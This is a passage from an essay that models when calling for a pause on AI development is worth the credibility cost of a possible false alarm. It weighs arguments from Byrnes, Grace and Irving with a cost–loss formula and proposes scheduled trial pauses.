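Early support might turn out to be necessary, so the writer didn't conclude that campaigners should have kept quiet. The writer advised them to say plainly that nobody knows the date and that it could well be more than a decade away. A caller who does this is trying to make d smaller, so that calling early does less damage.

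A pause could also damage credibility if it happened and turned out to have been pointless. In an online discussion about whether developers should pause scaling up language models, one participant feared that people would come to associate an AI pause with an overreaction to nothing, and that politicians would dread the headlines. Legislators did scoff at the next request after the 1976 swine flu vaccinations. This worry matters only if q is high, since nobody can resent a pause that never took place. Another participant answered that a pause that produced good safety research wouldn't look pointless, and that its supporters should say in advance what would count as success.

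Byrnes (2023) gives a different reason to be wary of some pauses in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He expects that the AI that transforms the world will be very dangerous, but that it will not be a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. He argues that a pause in training ever larger models would probably help if he is wrong and language models do lead to that AI. If he is right, the pause would probably backfire, because researchers who couldn't scale up would put more effort into inventing better algorithms. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by this, though he regretted the word "plateau", since language models might keep improving at some things and still never be able to do others.

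Byrnes's worry counts against the call, but not as a loss of credibility, because the harm would arise even if nobody remembered the false alarm. If a mistaken pause raised the chance of a later catastrophe by two percentage points, that would add 2 to the harm from a heeded false alarm in the example and raise the threshold from 5.7 to 7.4 percent. Developers who ignore the call don't switch to algorithms either, so the worry matters less the lower q is.

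Listeners may also stop responding for good reasons. As one reader of the wolf argument put it, a shepherd might lose a hundred times the cost of a warning if the wolf came, while his neighbors would lose only ten times the cost. The twentieth false alarm could still be worth it to him but not to them. A government that cares mostly about falling behind a rival has a larger C than the people asking it to pause, so it will rationally lose patience sooner. For someone calling on that government to pause, d is high no matter how sound the warning was.

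Jones held earlier warnings against the new ones from Coxon and Hubinger, which is at least anecdotal evidence that d is above zero. But he also complained that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, so he might have dismissed their warnings even without the earlier ones. One hostile article isn't enough to estimate how many points a false alarm subtracts.

The rule ignores a drawback of holding back, which is that other people can learn to expect it. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, modeled a public agency that privately learns of threats and wants people to listen both now and in the future. An agency with a poor reputation plays down the threat, one with a good reputation sometimes exaggerates it, and only an agency with a middling reputation shares everything it knows. If people who warn about AI manage their credibility this way, a listener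 can no longer take their silence as a sign of safety, or their alarm at face value.

People worried about AI can publish their estimate of the danger without also calling for a pause. Someone who thinks the danger is 3 percent likely would probably lose less credibility this way if nothing happened. Bakshi and Pinker similarly recommend that governments treat public warnings about terrorism and the deployment of security forces as two separate decisions.

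### The case for calling early

Katja Grace, who doubts that there will ever be a fire alarm for AI, thinks people are much too afraid of being wrong. If the loss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, she argues, preventing it is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. Her arithmetic is right, since ninety-nine false alarms and one real one add up to 100C, which equals L, so the villagers break even.

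But that holds only if the hundredth call works as well as the first. If each false alarm makes the villagers 1 percent less likely to come than before, warning is still better than never warning at all, as long as there are no more than 68 false alarms before the wolf comes. If each one makes them 10 percent less likely to come, the limit is 22, and by then only one call in ten would get a response.

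Even 22 false alarms is a lot more than most critics of AI warnings would tolerate. So Grace's conclusion that one or two shouldn't ruin anyone's credibility holds even if the cry-wolf effect is fairly strong, as long as the real danger does come and someone calls for a pause when it does.

Grace knows that listeners punish false alarms, but she thinks they shouldn't, at least when the warning was honest and the stated chance was low. She wants people to collect the predictions that a person or movement has made and score them properly, instead of ridiculing every danger that didn't arrive. That would lower d for honest callers and raise it for careless ones. But it would take time, and someone deciding this month has to work with listeners as they are. Grace's advice fits the rule only if d is near zero, w is low, or p is already well above the cost–loss ratio.

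Some people think w is low. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50 percent, and thinks the important answers will come too late. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that there would be no survivable first attempt also suggests a low w. If that is right, there may never be a better moment to call for a pause, and a caller who saves credibility for one may never get to use it.

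In the example, reducing w from 0.5 to 0.1 while keeping d at 0.1 lowers the threshold from 5.7 to 2.0 percent if developers are sure to pause, and from 20.6 to 5.7 percent if there is a one-in-five chance that they will. A 50 percent chance of disaster would be well above any of these thresholds. But p covers only the danger that the pause would prevent, and a 50 percent chance that AI eventually kills everyone does not mean a 50 percent chance that the next generation of systems will.

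The same pessimism tends to lower q, because developers have less reason to pause today if the evidence won't be clear until it's too late. With w at 0.1 and only a 1 in 20 chance that developers heed the call, the threshold rises back to about 17 percent. So this argument for calling early is stronger for a caller who already has some influence, such as the head of a large AI company, than for an outsider.

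The other argument is that a first pause is practice for later ones. The participant who feared an overreaction to nothing listed this as a counterpoint. Once governments and companies had agreed to a pause and verified it, they would know how to do it again, and one successful policy might make the next easier to pass. Something like this seems to have happened after the swine flu and year-2000 alarms.

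In the example, a pause called when there was no danger would still be worthwhile if the practice made developers just over two percentage points more likely to heed the next call. Small changes in that likelihood matter whether they are gains or losses, so people who count lost credibility against a pause ought to count the benefit of practice too, and vice versa.

The practice comes only if somebody pauses, while a false alarm may cost credibility even if nobody does. If g is the gain in later compliance from having paused once, the credibility cost becomes

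K = w × (d − qg) × (L − C)

If developers are sure to pause, practice cancels the cry-wolf effect when g is as large as d, but if the chance that they pause is one in five, g must be five times as large as d. The practice argument is therefore weak for calls like the 2023 letter, which no company followed, and much stronger for an agreement among a few companies already inclined to slow down.

Practice may also be possible without a false alarm. No one in Carnation mistakes the weekly siren test for a dam failure. Companies and governments could likewise agree to a short trial pause with a published start and end, stop a few training runs, and find out whether outside inspectors could confirm that the runs had stopped. This wouldn't require anyone to predict a disaster, so no one would be wrong if none came. People might still complain about the lost weeks, but they would have agreed to the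 pause beforehand.
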